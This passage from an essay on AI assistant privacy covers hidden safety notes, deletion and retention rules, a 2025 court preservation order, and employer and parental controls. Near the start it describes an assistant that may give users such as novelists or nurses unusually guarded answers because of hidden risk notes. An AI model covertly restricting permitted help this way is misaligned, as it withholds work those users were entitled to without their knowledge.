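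Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the scores were whole numbers from 1 to 5, between 16.5% and 66% of the notes got less than full marks for accuracy, depending on whether the imperfect notes all scored 1 or all scored 4. Many of the faults may have been trivial, but even a trivial one in a note about suicide could matter to the person it describes.

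OpenAI describes no way for users to read, correct or delete these notes. A novelist who researches poisons, or a nurse who asks about overdoses, could therefore get unusually guarded answers without knowing why. Comparing personalised with unpersonalised chats won't reveal this hidden adaptation, because the notes can affect both.

Errors of this kind could be common even with a good system, because real danger is rare. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is at serious risk, and the system writes a note about 90% of them and about 1% of everyone else. The chance that a user with a note is really at risk is

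0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08

so about eleven notes in twelve would concern people who weren't at risk. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

A company could still be right to use the notes. If helping a person in danger does 50 times as much good as a needlessly cautious answer does harm, Horvitz's threshold for acting without asking is 1/51, or about 2%, and a probability of 8% is well above that.

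The same probability would not justify calling the police, because a mistaken report could do enormous harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a separate process with more checks. Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff review them in context, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It also bans users for planning violence and tries to stop them from opening new accounts, which deliberately removes another way to start over. Neither announcement says whether the reviewers can read the safety summaries.

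So the case for safety notes is mainly a reason not to let users switch them off or delete them at will, and a weaker reason to keep users from ever learning about them. Someone planning an attack might use that knowledge to avoid detection, so immediate disclosure would sometimes be a mistake. But OpenAI could tell most people once a note had expired, or let an outside reviewer handle disputes. In the EU, the notes are very probably personal data, and those about suicide are probably health data, so users can already request them, subject to the GDPR's exceptions.

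### What deletion leaves, and when a court forbids it

Deletion normally takes time. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately and that OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may also keep copies of temporary chats and logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

OpenAI can keep some data longer to meet security needs and legal obligations, and it can also keep chats that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the user's account. Users can't have a chat deleted once OpenAI can no longer connect it to them, so anyone who wants to keep a chat from being retained this way has to act before then. If a customised version of ChatGPT passes a user's data to another company, that company's policy applies to that data.

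A court order can override a company's usual deletion rules. *The New York Times* and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and feared that deleted chats might include evidence of people using ChatGPT to get around their paywalls. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output data that it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. The order applied to free users and to Plus, Pro and Team subscribers, but not to Enterprise or Edu customers.

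OpenAI challenged the order and lost, and Wang denied a user's request to intervene. The duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, though OpenAI had to keep data it had already preserved. During those months, people could still keep a deleted chat out of later answers, but they couldn't have it erased. OpenAI announced the order publicly, so users could find out that deletion no longer worked as promised. The power to know deserves its own protection because a court may have sound reasons to forbid deletion, but there is seldom a reason to hide the order from users.

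### Accounts that belong to somebody else

People who use an assistant through work may have even less control. Google announced in *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations* (2026) that employers can decide whether their staff may use temporary chats in Gemini or delete conversations. Both are allowed by default. Any retention rules the employer has set in Google Vault, a tool for preserving company records, take priority.

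Anthropic gives employers similar powers. On its Team and Enterprise plans, memory is off until an owner turns it on, and turning it off again permanently deletes everyone's memories at once. An employee could lose a year of useful context this way without choosing to. Owners can't view or edit an individual's memories in the product, but administrators can export them, along with incognito chats, which Anthropic keeps for at least 30 days. OpenAI makes temporary chats available to eligible Enterprise customers for 30 days.

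Employers may need these records for audits or lawsuits, and some industries have to keep them by law. When the records are kept, "temporary" and "incognito" mean little more than that the chat doesn't appear in the employee's own history. If the teacher from the earlier example used the school's account to ask about leaving their job, and mentioned the difficult head of department, an administrator might be able to read the question even after a reset. The teacher would be better off using a personal account.

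Parents have narrower control. If a teenager's ChatGPT account is linked to a parent's, the parent can manage some of its memory settings, according to OpenAI. Parents can't read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its systems and reviewers find signs of acute distress, and then shares only what they need to keep the teenager safe. This is sensible for most families, since a parent can switch off a memory that seems to be doing harm without learning what is in it. It works less well when the parent is the problem, because a teenager who has told ChatGPT about trouble at home may want those memories gone, or may badly want to keep them, and the parent may control the setting.
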